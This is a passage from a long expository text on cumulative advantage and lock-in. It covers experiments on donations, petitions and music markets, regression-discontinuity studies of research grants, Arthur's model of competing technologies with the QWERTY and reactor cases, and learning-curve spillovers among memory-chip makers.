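| Kickstarter, 2014 | 1 donation | 1.11 donations | 2.49 | 1.4 |
| Epinions, 2014 | 1 rating | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 | 3.5 |
| Change.org, 2014 | 12 signatures | 1.74 signatures | 2.32 | 0.05 |
| Change.org, 2016 | 59 signatures instead of 5 | 0.47 signatures | 0.81 | 0.006 |

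### What larger gifts imply for p

An experiment with a single size of gift can show that feedback exists, but estimating the feedback exponent, p, requires at least two sizes. Four donors should attract new ones 4^p times as fast as one donor. That is four times as fast at p = 1, twice as fast at p = 1/2 and no faster at p = 0.

The 2014 team also ran this test on Kickstarter. They gave some projects nothing, others 1 percent of their goal from one donor, and others 4 percent from four donors. At least one further donor contributed to 32 percent of the projects that were given nothing, 74 percent of those with one gift, and 87 percent of those with four. The first gift made a large difference, but the difference between one gift and four was not statistically significant.

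Van de Rijt reports that projects with four gifts collected 1.91 times as many later donations in total as projects with one, which gives a p of about 0.47. On Epinions, reviews with four gifts collected 0.91 times as many positive ratings as those with one, so p is about zero. In the 2016 petition experiment, raising the starting count from 5 to 59 multiplied later signatures by 1.7, excluding repeat signers, which gives a p of about 0.22. With repeat signers included, p is 0.03.

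These values are rough. The Kickstarter ratio is statistically compatible with no effect beyond the first gift. When p is between 0 and 1, later donations pull the ratio of totals towards 1, so it somewhat understates p. Still, all the estimates are far below the value near 1 found for citations.

The first donation seems to be a special case. Later donations were about 4.3 times as high after one gift as after none, but only 1.91 times as high after four gifts as after one. Price's rule for citations, in which gains are proportional to the current count plus a constant, matches the first ratio if the constant is 0.3, but it then predicts 3.3 for the second. A first backer may convince visitors that a project is serious, and three more may add little to that impression.

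When p is below 1, an arbitrary lead can persist in absolute terms while shrinking in relative terms. Kickstarter projects that received a gift stayed ahead throughout the study, but in the test that varied the size of the gift, they were no more likely to reach their funding goals. The 2014 team concluded that cumulative advantage alone may be unable to produce the runaway inequality that people often attribute to it.

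### When crowds correct themselves

Van de Rijt argues that a false lead usually disappears even though it influences people. Suppose 95 percent of early choosers happened to pick option A, which only 15 percent of people would choose on their own. If the next people compromise between their own taste and the crowd's, about 55 percent of them pick A. Once there are as many of them as early choosers, A's displayed share has fallen to 75 percent. That lower share influences later choosers less, so it falls further. A can lock in only if the probability that the next person chooses it is at least as high as the share who have already chosen it.

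Writing the argument as a formula also shows how fast the false part of the lead shrinks. Let f be A's displayed share, q the share of people who would choose A unprompted, and w the weight people give to popularity, so that the next person picks A with probability (1 − w)q + wf. After N people have chosen, one more choice changes f by about −(1 − w)(f − q)/N on average. Together, these changes shrink the false part of the lead, f − q, in proportion to N^−(1−w).

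At w = 1, this is the Pólya urn, in which nothing pulls the share back. For any smaller w, the lead eventually decays, but this can take a very long time. In the example above, A loses its majority once the total number of choices has grown about fivefold if w is 1/2, and almost 4,000-fold if w is 0.9.

Van de Rijt reanalysed several experiments and found that the response was weaker than the signal in each. In Solomon Asch's conformity studies in the 1950s, people heard everyone before them give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and then answered wrongly themselves 37 percent of the time. This fell to 9 percent when one earlier person had answered correctly. Margetts and colleagues studied petitions and found that showing more than a million signatures instead of fewer than 100 raised the chance of signing from 62 to 67 percent, which implies a p below 0.01.

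Van de Rijt split each Music Lab world's downloads into two halves and compared the ranking of songs in each half with their quality. The rank correlation was higher in the second half in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the first experiment, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 in the first half and from 0.73 to 0.81 in the second, about as high as if listeners had ignored each other (0.79). This is compatible with the unpredictability that Salganik and colleagues found, because they measured the size of a song's success and van de Rijt measured its rank. Influence can exaggerate the best song's lead without putting a worse song first. In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues also concluded from an experiment that social influence does not have to make a market unpredictable.

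The same reanalysis includes a laboratory game with less reassuring results. Players guessed which of two urns a ball had come from after seeing all earlier guesses. When about 90 percent of earlier guesses were wrong, 77 percent of the next guesses were also wrong, and when 64 percent were wrong, 57 percent of the next guesses were. A line through these two points gives a w of nearly 0.8. At that weight, the number of guesses would have to grow about 200-fold before a 90 percent majority for the wrong urn reversed, and each game had only 20 or 40 players. Two points are weak evidence for such an estimate, but they show how a lead that must eventually decay can still last longer than the contest.

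Van de Rijt therefore ran a longer experiment, in which 5,068 people chose between two options, such as two pictures, pieces of music or election candidates. When people couldn't see others' choices, 31 to 41 percent chose the less popular option in each of the seven pairs. Van de Rijt gave that option a false lead, with about 93 percent of the starting votes (100 to 7, for example). The first hundred people chose it about half the time. By the end, the option most people preferred on their own had a majority in all seven pairs. There were fewer than 150 false votes per pair, compared with about 3,500 real choices, so there was ample time for correction. A lead built from thousands of real votes would last much longer.

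Another version of the experiment did produce lock-in. Each participant saw only the options that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked, and if both had picked the same one, the computer recorded that choice automatically. If c is the probability that someone with a real choice picks A, the next choice is A with probability f² + 2f(1 − f)c. This exceeds A's current share, f, whenever c is above one half, however far ahead A already is. In two of the seven pairs, showing popularity counts raised c for the worse option from 40 and 31 percent to 54 and 55 percent, and that option took over. Popularity has a much stronger effect when it determines which options people see as well as what they think of them. This fits the higher p for citations, where authors find papers through other papers' references.

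### Just above and just below a grant cutoff

Some funding rules come close to assigning early success at random. The Dutch research council ranks young scientists who apply for its €250,000 "Veni" grant and funds everyone above a cutoff. Applicants just above the cutoff should be almost identical to those just below it, so any jump in later career success at the cutoff is probably an effect of the grant. This comparison is called a regression discontinuity design.

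Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, followed the later success of applicants to four large grant competitions. After four years, the narrowest winners had received about €40,000 more than the narrowest losers, not counting the first grant. After eight years, the gap was about €180,000, and the winners had received more than twice as much as the losers. Winners were also more likely to be full professors 10 to 16 years after the competition, at 28 percent compared with 19 percent.

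The absolute gap grew, but by less than the arbitrary initial lead. Over eight years, each euro of the first grant brought in about 72 cents of further funding. This extra funding equalled 40 percent of the difference in later funding between the best and worst applicants.

Much of the gap came from losers who stopped applying. For the next grant up, 59 percent of narrow winners applied and 26 percent won, while only 40 percent of narrow losers applied and 10 percent won. Among those who applied, the success rate was about 44 percent for earlier winners and 25 percent for earlier losers. If losers had applied as often as winners but kept their own success rate, about 15 percent of them would have won, closing 30 percent of the gap. If the additional applications had succeeded at the winners' rate, they would have closed about half of it. Bol and colleagues found that the losers had chosen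 not to compete, rather than leaving academia or the country. The calculation assumes that those who stayed away were as good as those who applied. If the weaker losers dropped out, earlier winners had an even greater advantage with reviewers than these figures suggest.

Winning the earlier grant did not lead to more publications or citations, so better research doesn't seem to explain the winners' later success. Reviewers may have valued the grant as a mark of distinction, or the money may have given the winners time to write better proposals.

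Later studies mostly support the funding result. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) tested it in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*. Their data covered more than 109,000 applications to six funders, according to FNR's *Back to Research with Impact*. RoRI, the institute behind the study, reports in *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science* that early winners were more likely to win again across several funders and countries.

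*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) covers 814 applicants who reached the final stage for early-career awards from the UK's Medical Research Council. Winners later raised more research income but again showed no overall gain in publications or citations, although women who won were cited more than women who lost. This design is weaker than comparing applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff, because it adjusts only for differences that the council recorded, such as age and previous funding.

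Other work has found, by contrast, that researchers who narrowly missed a grant but stayed in science later had more impact than narrow winners. *Early-career setback and future career impact*, published in 2019, offers two kinds of explanation. Failure may teach people or spur them on, or it may drive out the less determined and leave a stronger group behind, in which case losing would not have helped anyone. The finding may be fragile, since a reviewer of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* noted that it seemed to come from only one of the six funders studied.

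If all rejected applicants kept applying, the funding gap between them and the winners should be smaller. *Science Utopia?* (2026) simulated research communities of 500 AI agents in which every applicant near the cutoff reapplied. Narrow winners gained no detectable extra funding over three years. But the estimate was imprecise, and simulated reviewers may not value past grants as human reviewers do.

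### How long these studies could follow a lead

Apart from the grant studies, these experiments cover short periods. The Epinions and Change.org results of 2014 come from two weeks of observation, the Wikipedia result from a month, and each Music Lab experiment from under three months. Two weeks is nearly the whole active life of a petition, since the petitions had practically stopped gaining signatures by the end. But a song or a reputation can last for decades, and the experiments cover only the early part of that time. The Dutch study covers a substantial part of a career, but it follows a single grant, so it cannot show whether a scientist with four grants increases their lead faster than one with two.

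The gifts were also too small to trigger some kinds of feedback. Change.org features its most popular petitions on its homepage, and van de Rijt and colleagues stayed well below the number of signatures needed to appear there. Their low estimate therefore includes the effect of seeing a larger number, but not the effect of the extra readers a homepage feature brings. Above such a threshold, p could be much higher.

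Van de Rijt expects lasting lock-in mainly where something prevents people from trying the less popular option or makes it less useful. Unlike a good song, which is just as enjoyable if nobody else downloads it, a technology may be much less useful if everyone else has adopted a rival.

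## Keyboards and reactors: competing technologies and lock-in

A telephone is useless if nobody else has one, and it becomes more useful with each person who gets one. Economists call this a *network effect*. Technologies can also improve with use because their makers learn from experience. In both cases, each adoption makes the next one more attractive, so a technology that happens to get ahead may win even if it isn't the best. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) built a simple model of how this leads to *lock-in*, a state in which one option is so far ahead that every new adopter chooses it.

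### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

Technologies A and B compete to replace an obsolete one. People arrive one at a time in random order, choose A or B and keep it for good. Half lean towards A and half towards B. When nobody has adopted either technology, people get g more value from the one they lean towards. Each adoption of a technology then adds v to its value for later adopters. If A has n adopters and B has m, A's lead is d = n − m.

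Someone who leans towards B gets an extra g + v·m from choosing B and v·n from choosing A. They choose A, against their own taste, once v·n is greater than g + v·m, which means

d > g/v

By the same reasoning, someone who leans towards A chooses the other technology once d is below −g/v. Between these two thresholds, everyone follows their own taste, so the lead rises or falls by one with equal probability. Beyond either threshold, everyone chooses the leader, and from then on its lead grows with each arrival.

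Having more adopters doesn't help a technology gain more until its lead reaches the threshold, so p in the growth law is zero until then. After that, the leading technology gains every new adopter. Only the absolute gap matters, so a lead of 15 to 10 is as strong as one of 1,015 to 1,010, whereas in a Pólya urn the second would be almost a tie.

Lock-in occurs only if v is positive. If v is zero (constant returns), the thresholds are infinitely far away, so everyone always follows their own taste. The lead fluctuates, but its typical size grows only as the square root of the number of adoptions. After 10,000 adoptions it is around 100, which gives the leader about 50.5 percent of the market, and the shares keep converging on one half.

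If v is negative (diminishing returns), popularity makes a technology less attractive. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as builders use up the good dam sites. Once A's lead passes a threshold, even people who lean towards A choose B, so the lead shrinks and the market again splits evenly.

### What a lead of five is worth

In a survey of the subject, the economic historian Puffert adapts an example from Arthur in which people value their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 8, and each adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. If anyone who is indifferent joins the majority, either technology locks in once it leads by 2/0.1, or 20, adoptions. If each adoption adds 0.2 instead, a lead of 10 is enough.

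Let P(d) be the probability that A wins from a lead of d. The next arrival moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability, so

P(d) = ½P(d − 1) + ½P(d + 1)

Each value of P is the average of its neighbours, so P rises in a straight line from 0 at d = −10 to 1 at d = 10. This gives P(d) = (d + 10)/20. A technology ahead by 5 therefore wins with probability 15/20, or 0.75.

The expected number of further adoptions before lock-in, D(d), follows the same rule, except that each step adds one adoption:

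D(d) = 1 + ½D(d − 1) + ½D(d + 1)

The average number of adoptions remaining from a lead of d is D(d) = (10 − d)(10 + d), which is zero at both thresholds, d = −10 and d = 10. The contest lasts an average of 5 × 15 = 75 more adoptions from a lead of 5, and 100 from a tie.

Stronger returns to adoption bring the thresholds closer together, which makes the same lead more decisive and the contest shorter. With g at 2:

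| Value added by each adoption (v) | Thresholds | Chance that a lead of 5 wins | Average further adoptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | ±40 | 0.56 | 1,575 |
| 0.1 | ±20 | 0.63 | 375 |
| 0.2 | ±10 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 0.4 | ±5 | 1 | 0 |

Narrow thresholds also give the more popular technology less time to overcome a rival's head start. Suppose that 55 percent of arrivals lean towards B, but B starts five adoptions behind. The formula for unequal odds in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives B a 95 percent chance of winning if the thresholds are at ±20, but only about 65 percent if they are at ±10.

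The model leaves a lot out. Adopters can't wait and don't look ahead, and nobody owns A or B or sets a price for it. Arthur notes that if the benefits of adoption eventually run out, the two technologies can share the market.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known application is to the typewriter. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, begins with Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose machine jammed when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the jamming, and Remington began making the typewriter in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines existed in the United States. Rivals were appearing with other keyboards and with mechanisms that couldn't jam in the same way. One keyboard, the "Ideal", had a main row of ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by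 the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

David's explanation was touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which typists learned on Remington's keyboard from the start. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the keyboard that most offices had. Rival manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so the manufacturers adopted Remington's layout. David considered the result a mistake. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented a different layout in the 1930s, and David cited US Navy experiments in which the time it saved repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

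Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was the worse keyboard. Their Reason article, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes the Navy report, which they had tracked down. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard and sped up from 32 to 56 words a minute in 83 hours, while 18 who took more training on QWERTY improved by only 28 percent. But the report compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the QWERTY group's average on the first four tests with its average on the last four. Averaging the starting scores alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain almost by half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was serving in the Navy at the time and reportedly ran the experiment himself.

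Better evidence suggests a small advantage for Dvorak or none. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put the advantage at 2 to 6 percent. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, measured 4 percent, but tested only eight typists, who typed common letter pairs instead of ordinary text. Puffert quotes a higher estimate of about 10 percent from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman. A 1956 US government test of 20 typists found no case for switching.

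For most people, a 4 percent gain in speed is too small to justify the time spent retraining. If retraining takes 83 hours, as in the Navy experiment, a typist has to type for about 2,100 hours to save that much time. Someone who types for an hour each working day would need almost nine years.

Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, deny that the QWERTY layout was an accident. They argue that Sholes put letters on neighbouring typebars only if they rarely occur together in English. In the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, they count 146 times that QWERTY would have made neighbouring typebars strike in succession, compared with 2,358 for Dvorak's layout. This is strong evidence that QWERTY suited the first machines. They also argue that the layout is still efficient because common letter sequences alternate between the hands, but they tested this on only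 fifteen short sequences.

None of this disproves lock-in, since the model doesn't require the winner to be worse. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's argument about typing lessons. They suggested that makers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that any did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant. David's account of how QWERTY won is still plausible, but most of the evidence that its victory was costly has not held up.

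### Reactors, and technologies that improve with use

Keyboard layouts are easy to compare because they stay the same however many people use them. When technologies improve with experience, telling whether the better one won is much harder. Arthur's second example covers this case and assumes that everyone has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption. Technology B is worth only 4 at first but gains 0.3. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, so B is never adopted. Yet B would have been as good as A after 30 adoptions, and after 90 it would have been worth 31 to A's 19. The group's total payoff, counted from the first adopter, would have been higher with B after about 60 adoptions.

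Nuclear power may have followed this pattern. Most civilian reactors are light-water reactors, which are cooled with ordinary water. In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan argued that this design won because of circumstances that soon passed. In Puffert's summary of the argument, engineers had already developed light-water reactors for submarines, and the US government wanted to show quickly, during the Cold War, that nuclear technology had a peaceful use. It therefore took the design that was ready without looking for the most efficient one. Each new plant then added to the engineering experience with light water, which made it the sensible choice for the next plant. Cowan gave scientific and engineering reasons to think that other designs might have been better if they had been developed as much.

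The evidence supports only "might", because nobody developed the other designs that much. Arthur's account of steam cars has the same limitation. Petrol cars gained a decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two models were temporarily better than steam cars and large manufacturers switched to them. A 1970 NASA study concluded that a steam system could weigh about as much as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel, but this was an estimate for a car that nobody had built in large numbers.

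In the reactor case, a government created the early lead for political reasons and learning made it last, whereas in Arthur's model the early lead is random. The number of reactors was small and engineers learned a great deal from each one, which in the model means a large v and narrow thresholds. A handful of early orders could therefore have been enough to cause lock-in.

### Would someone have fixed it?

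Liebowitz and Margolis object more generally that people can profit from preventing a bad outcome. In the example where B improves faster, suppose that a company owns B and knows how good it will become. It pays the first adopter 6 to choose B over A, the next 5.7 and so on, until B is worth as much as an unused A after 20 adoptions. These payments add up to 63. The company can then charge for B's growing advantage, and it recovers the 63 by the 41st adoption. Real companies do something similar. Weyl and White, in *Let the Right "One" Win*, observe that platforms often get customers to join together at the start by making their money later, from usage. They think this greatly reduces the danger of lock-in to a worse option, though it raises the danger that a market splits among too many platforms.

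Liebowitz and Margolis set a strict test for market failure. A worse option must survive even though people could have foreseen a better one and switching would be worth the cost. If early events only decide between equally good options, such as which side of the road to drive on, nothing is lost. They argued that nobody had demonstrated a case that met this test.

Puffert replies that most claims about lock-in were never about such cases. The company that owns B can act only if it knows the payoffs, and with a new technology people often learn them after the choice is effectively over. Much of the disagreement is about whether to call an outcome inefficient when it is worse than another but nobody could reasonably have avoided it. The answer doesn't affect whether a head start lasts, because an early lead can be permanent even when reversing it would be a waste of money.

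British coal wagons are the best candidate for a costly lock-in that someone could have fixed. They remained small and antiquated until the mid-twentieth century, and mining companies owned many of them. The historian Peter Scott, whom Puffert cites, estimated that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent and earned society a 24 percent return. But a railway would have saved little until a large share of the wagons had changed, and regulation entitled the owners of old wagons to compensation. The wagons were replaced only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines. Whether this case meets Liebowitz and Margolis's test depends on what it would have cost to change the rules earlier, which Scott did not estimate.

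### Do groups get stuck in the laboratory?

In the historical cases, experts disagree about which technology was better. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, avoided this problem by making up the technologies. They put 80 people into groups of four, each with two players of one type and two of another, like buyers and sellers. In every round, each player chose between two platforms, and players did best on a platform with many of the other type and few of their own. For the first five of 15 rounds, only one platform was open, usually the worse one.

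The payoffs, which a later replication reproduces, could lock players into the worse platform. In one version, each player earned 9 points a round after fees if all four were on the better platform, and 7 if all four were on the worse one. A player who left the worse platform while the other three stayed earned 1, so each player did best to stay as long as the others did.

Even so, the groups played 60 of these contests and never got stuck on the worse platform. According to a summary by HKUST (2010), Hossain's university in Hong Kong, a better platform with a higher fee took four rounds to reach 90 percent of the market. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of lock-in lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agreed that the theory of lock-in should probably be abandoned,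 except perhaps for languages, where switching is difficult.

The result depended on the payoffs. In *Platform Selection in the Lab*, Heggedal and Helland (2014) repeated the experiment with Norwegian students and got much the same result. They then nearly doubled a single payoff, the reward for a player who was on the worse platform with both players of the other type and no competitor. In theory the change shouldn't have mattered, because the excluded competitor would want to follow and no group could stay in that position for long. With the original payoffs, the better platform had kept over 80 percent of the market after a few rounds of free choice. With the new ones, in the contests where the worse platform was also the more expensive, the better platform had less than 30 percent in the last ten rounds.

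Heggedal and Helland also found that a head start for the worse platform lowered the probability that a player chose the better one. The drop was 11 percentage points under the new payoffs and 9 under the original ones, though the second figure is less certain. This was still not lock-in, because under the new payoffs the groups did not settle on either platform: 27 percent of players switched from one round to the next, compared with 4 percent under the original ones.

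Switching was much easier in both experiments than in Arthur's model, where people choose once and for all. Players could switch in every round without having to retrain or replace any equipment, and a player who tried and failed to lead the others away lost 6 points. A group of four also needs only a few people to move before everyone benefits. The experiments are good evidence that small groups can solve the coordination problem when switching is free, but they provide little evidence about whether a million typists could. *The Qwerty Phenomenon* argues that earlier studies rejected lock-in because they ignored people's bias towards what they already have.

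### Ways out of lock-in

Converters weaken lock-in by letting the users of one technology benefit from the adopters of another. If a converter gives each technology a share c of the benefit from its rival's adoptions, a lead of d is worth only v(1 − c)d, and the thresholds move out to g/(v(1 − c)). When the thresholds are at ±10 and A is ahead by 15, A has already won. A converter with c = 1/2 moves the thresholds to ±20 and reopens the contest, although A still wins with probability 35/40, or 0.875. With a perfect converter (c = 1), the thresholds disappear.

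Compatibility with what people already own has a similar effect. The DOS operating system lost its users to Windows. In *Typing Errors*, Liebowitz and Margolis observe that people who moved from DOS to Windows could keep their hardware, while those who moved to a Macintosh had to discard much of it.

A big enough difference in quality can also break lock-in, but the difference needed grows with the lead. In the earlier example, with g at 2 and v at 0.2, A might be 60 adoptions ahead when B improves. Even people who lean towards B will then choose it only if the improvement is worth more than 0.2 × 60 − 2 = 10, which is as much as their preferred technology was worth at the start. For people who lean towards A, it must be worth more than 14. An improvement of 12 moves the thresholds to leads of 50 and 70, so A's lead of 60 is midway between them and each technology has an even chance of winning.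 A subsidy of the same size would have the same effect, but a small subsidy would not change anyone's choice.

The gap can also open because the leader gets worse. Farmers in many places are locked in to chemical pesticides because spray drifting from neighbouring fields kills the insects that natural pest control relies on. Cowan and Gunby, in a study that Puffert reviews, found that new pests and growing resistance to pesticides have sometimes upset this lock-in.

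Expectations can help or hurt the leader. If buyers expect B to gain 30 more users than A over the next few years, that may be worth as much to them as 30 past adoptions. In the model in Ballard and Boosey's *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, players stay on their current platform as long as they are optimistic enough that others are on a compatible one. They are more likely to switch when they are more pessimistic and switching costs are lower.

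Sony lost a head start partly in this way. Its Betamax video recorder came out before JVC's VHS, but JVC shared its system with several major competitors, and its longer tapes could hold a whole American football game. Puffert recounts that manufacturers and shops increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so and expected it to become the standard. The rental shops that finally drove out Betamax appeared only after VHS had a strong lead. Liebowitz and Margolis attribute the result to the longer tapes alone.

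Finally, a new generation of technology can erase an older one's lead in users. Personal computers replaced many mainframes, and word processors replaced typewriters, although the older machines had far more users at first. This happens only if the old technology's advantage doesn't carry over. QWERTY survived the change from typewriters to computers because its advantage was the number of trained typists, who could use the same skills on the new machines. When David wrote in 1985, Apple was already selling a computer with a switch that changed the keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak's layout, but few people have wanted such a switch since.

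Railway gauges have outlasted all their original equipment for a similar reason. Railways almost never replace trains and track at the same time, so whichever they replace has to fit the other. The most common gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from the mining tramway where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience. North American railways agreed on a single gauge fairly quickly once long-distance traffic grew, but Spain has kept its own gauge, which would cost an estimated $5 billion to convert.

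## Memory chips: learning by doing when rivals learn too

Like reactor builders, most manufacturers learn from what they build. The more of a product a firm has made, the less the next unit costs. This can give the biggest producer a cumulative advantage, since lower costs let it charge less than its rivals, which can help it stay the biggest. The advantage is limited because each extra unit of experience lowers costs by less than the one before, and because some of what a firm learns leaks to its rivals.

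T. P. Wright noticed the pattern in aircraft factories in 1936. According to Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, Wright's estimates led engineers to accept a "20 percent learning curve", in which each doubling of cumulative output cuts the inputs needed per aircraft by 20 percent. The usual formula is

c = A·E^(−b)

where c is the cost of a unit, E is the firm's experience, A is the cost when E is 1, and b sets how fast costs fall. For a 20 percent fall per doubling, 2^(−b) must equal 0.8, so b is about 0.32. If firms also learn from each other, then

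E = own cumulative output + s × rivals' cumulative output

where s is the *spillover share*.

Suppose the leader has made 200 units and the follower 100. With s = 0, the leader has twice the experience, so its costs are 20 percent lower. With s = 1/3, the leader has 233 units of experience and the follower has 167, so the leader's costs are about 10 percent lower. With s = 1, both have 300 units of experience and the same costs.

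| Spillover share (s) | Leader's cost advantage at 200 and 100 units | After 1,000 more units each | After 2,000 more for the leader and 1,000 for the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.8% | 20% |
| 1/3 | 10% | 1.4% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both firms sell the same amount, the lead decays even if no knowledge leaks between them. The follower stays 100 units behind, but as sales accumulate, that gap falls from half of the leader's experience to a twelfth. To keep its 20 percent advantage, the leader must keep selling twice as much as the follower.

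Whether it can do so depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. If both firms pass their costs on to buyers, and a 1 percent lower price raises sales by about ε percent, then with s = 0 each firm's sales are proportional to E^(b·ε), so the feedback exponent p is b·ε. With b at 0.32, p is above 1 only if ε is above about 3.1. Spillovers raise that threshold, and an s of 1/3 doubles it when the two firms are nearly level.

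### Thirty-two makers of memory chips

Chip makers learn mainly to reduce waste. Early in the life of a new chip, as much as 90 percent of output may be faulty, and with experience the failure rate can fall below 10 percent. That alone cuts the cost of each working chip to about a ninth. If cost fell 20 percent with each doubling of experience, a ninefold drop would take about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase in experience.

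Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated both b and s for DRAM, the chips that computers use as working memory. They had quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of chip from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits. They had no data on any firm's costs, so they inferred them from the market price and each firm's market share. If every firm chooses its output taking the others' output as given, then

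marginal cost = price × (1 − market share/1.8)

where 1.8 is an estimate of how strongly demand for chips responds to price. A firm with 18 percent of the market must have costs at 90 percent of the price, and a firm with 36 percent must have costs at 80 percent. (The cost in this formula is net of the future savings that a firm expects from the experience, since a firm that is still learning will accept a lower price.) Irwin and Klenow then looked for the values of b and s that best explained how these inferred costs fell as output accumulated.

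Costs fell by 20 percent per doubling of experience on average, with estimates for individual chips between 14 and 29 percent. The spillover share averaged 0.28 for rivals in the same country and 0.32 for foreign ones, so a firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. But rivals together had typically made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so most of a typical firm's experience came from rivals. If other firms in the earlier example have made 600 units and s is 0.3, the leader's experience is 410 and the follower's is 340, so the leader's cost advantage shrinks from 20 percent to about 6 percent.

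Even so, a small cost advantage can matter a lot when profit margins are thin. If one of ten otherwise equal firms has 10 percent more past output than the rest, then with s at 0.3 it has about 1.9 percent more experience and 0.6 percent lower costs. By the pricing formula, this cost advantage gives it about 10 percent more sales, so its lead neither grows nor shrinks and p is about 1. The same calculation gives a p of about 0.8 for five firms and 1.2 for 18, the average number that made each type of chip. These values are calculated from the estimates and an assumption about how firms compete, not observed directly, but they suggest that learning in this industry was close to the borderline between leads that last and leads that fade.

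The estimates of s are less certain than those of the learning rate. Different assumptions about how strongly demand responds to price move s to about 0.2 or 0.4. Irwin and Klenow got precise results only by assuming that costs net of future savings, rather than current costs, follow the learning curve. If that is wrong, their figures overstate spillovers. When they allowed costs to fall over time as well as with experience, the learning rate for 1-megabit chips fell from 18 percent to 1.3 percent, although the average across all the chips fell only to 18 percent.

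Irwin and Klenow found no sign that Japanese firms learned faster than American ones. For six of the eight chip types they tested, they also rejected the idea that Japanese firms learned from American firms while sharing little in return. Many people in the 1980s had explained Japan's lead in one of these two ways. Knowledge passed between firms in different countries as easily as between firms in the same country, but Irwin and Klenow could not tell how. Engineers may have spread it by changing employers or talking to each other. Joint ventures are another possible route, though firms in a joint venture seemed to learn no more from each other than from outsiders.

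Goldberg and Juhász also find substantial learning across borders in a more recent model of the chip industry. They attribute it to technology transfers and to the customers and suppliers that chip factories share. Firms can withhold such knowledge, so s depends partly on policy and may fall when governments or firms restrict access to the newest technology.

### A new chip every few years

A lead in one generation of DRAM usually gave a firm little advantage in the next. Experience carried over significantly in only two of seven cases, from 4-kilobit to 16-kilobit chips and from 256-kilobit to 1-megabit chips. When the 64-kilobit chip arrived, seven firms with no DRAM experience entered the market and five established ones left. Since each generation lasted three to five years, Irwin and Klenow concluded that any advantage a government could give its chip makers would be short-lived.

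That conclusion may not hold for other chips. Gruber's *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (1998) studied EPROMs, which keep their contents when the power is off. It agreed that firms learned mostly from their own output and that the nationality of their rivals hardly mattered, but found widespread learning from one generation of chips to the next. Goldberg and Juhász find that making one product helps a firm make others.

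Experience does not always transfer easily, even within a firm. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes falling costs to deliberate work on improving yields, not to volume as such. Some of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only at the site where they developed it, so the firm loses that knowledge when it moves the process. IBM's engineers, however, reported that German and American plants quickly adopted each other's improvements.

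### When the leader cuts its price

So far, prices have followed costs. But a firm that knows it will learn from a sale can charge less to win it, and the leader and the follower may not be equally willing to do so. Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, modelled two firms that sell different versions of a product to a series of buyers with varying tastes. Each firm's willingness to cut its price depends on how much more it will earn in future if it wins the next sale than if it loses.

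Suppose that if the leader wins the sale, it will earn 100 in future profits and the follower will earn 10. If the follower wins, the leader will earn 60 and the follower 30. The leader will then give up as much as 40 to win the sale, and the follower as much as 20. The leader's limit is higher by 20, which is also the difference between the firms' combined profits when the leader wins (110) and when the follower wins (90). These two differences are equal whatever the numbers, so the leader has more to gain from the sale whenever combined profits are higher if it wins. They often are, because evenly matched firms drive each other's prices down.

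But the follower can have more to gain from a sale if the leader's costs have almost stopped falling, because the leader then learns very little from it while the follower learns a lot. If the leader would earn only 70 after winning, and the other figures stay the same, the leader will give up at most 10 to win, while the follower will still give up as much as 20.

In this model, *increasing dominance* means that the leader is more likely than the follower to make the next sale. A stronger property, which Cabral and Riordan call "increasing increasing dominance", is that this likelihood rises with the size of the lead. They proved that both properties hold if the firms care little enough about future profits, or care enough about them. In the first case, almost only current cost matters, and the leader has the lower cost. Between the two cases there are exceptions, and they constructed some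 in which a firm finishes learning after just two sales.

When a firm's chance of making the next sale rises with its lead, competition for the lead leaves both firms earning less than if neither could learn, although society as a whole is better off with learning. If firms can avoid running costs by leaving the market, a low price can drive the follower out. Otherwise the leader's dominance is temporary. The follower still makes an occasional sale because buyers' tastes vary, and if learning eventually stops, the follower's costs will fall to the leader's level.

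### Forgetting at Lockheed

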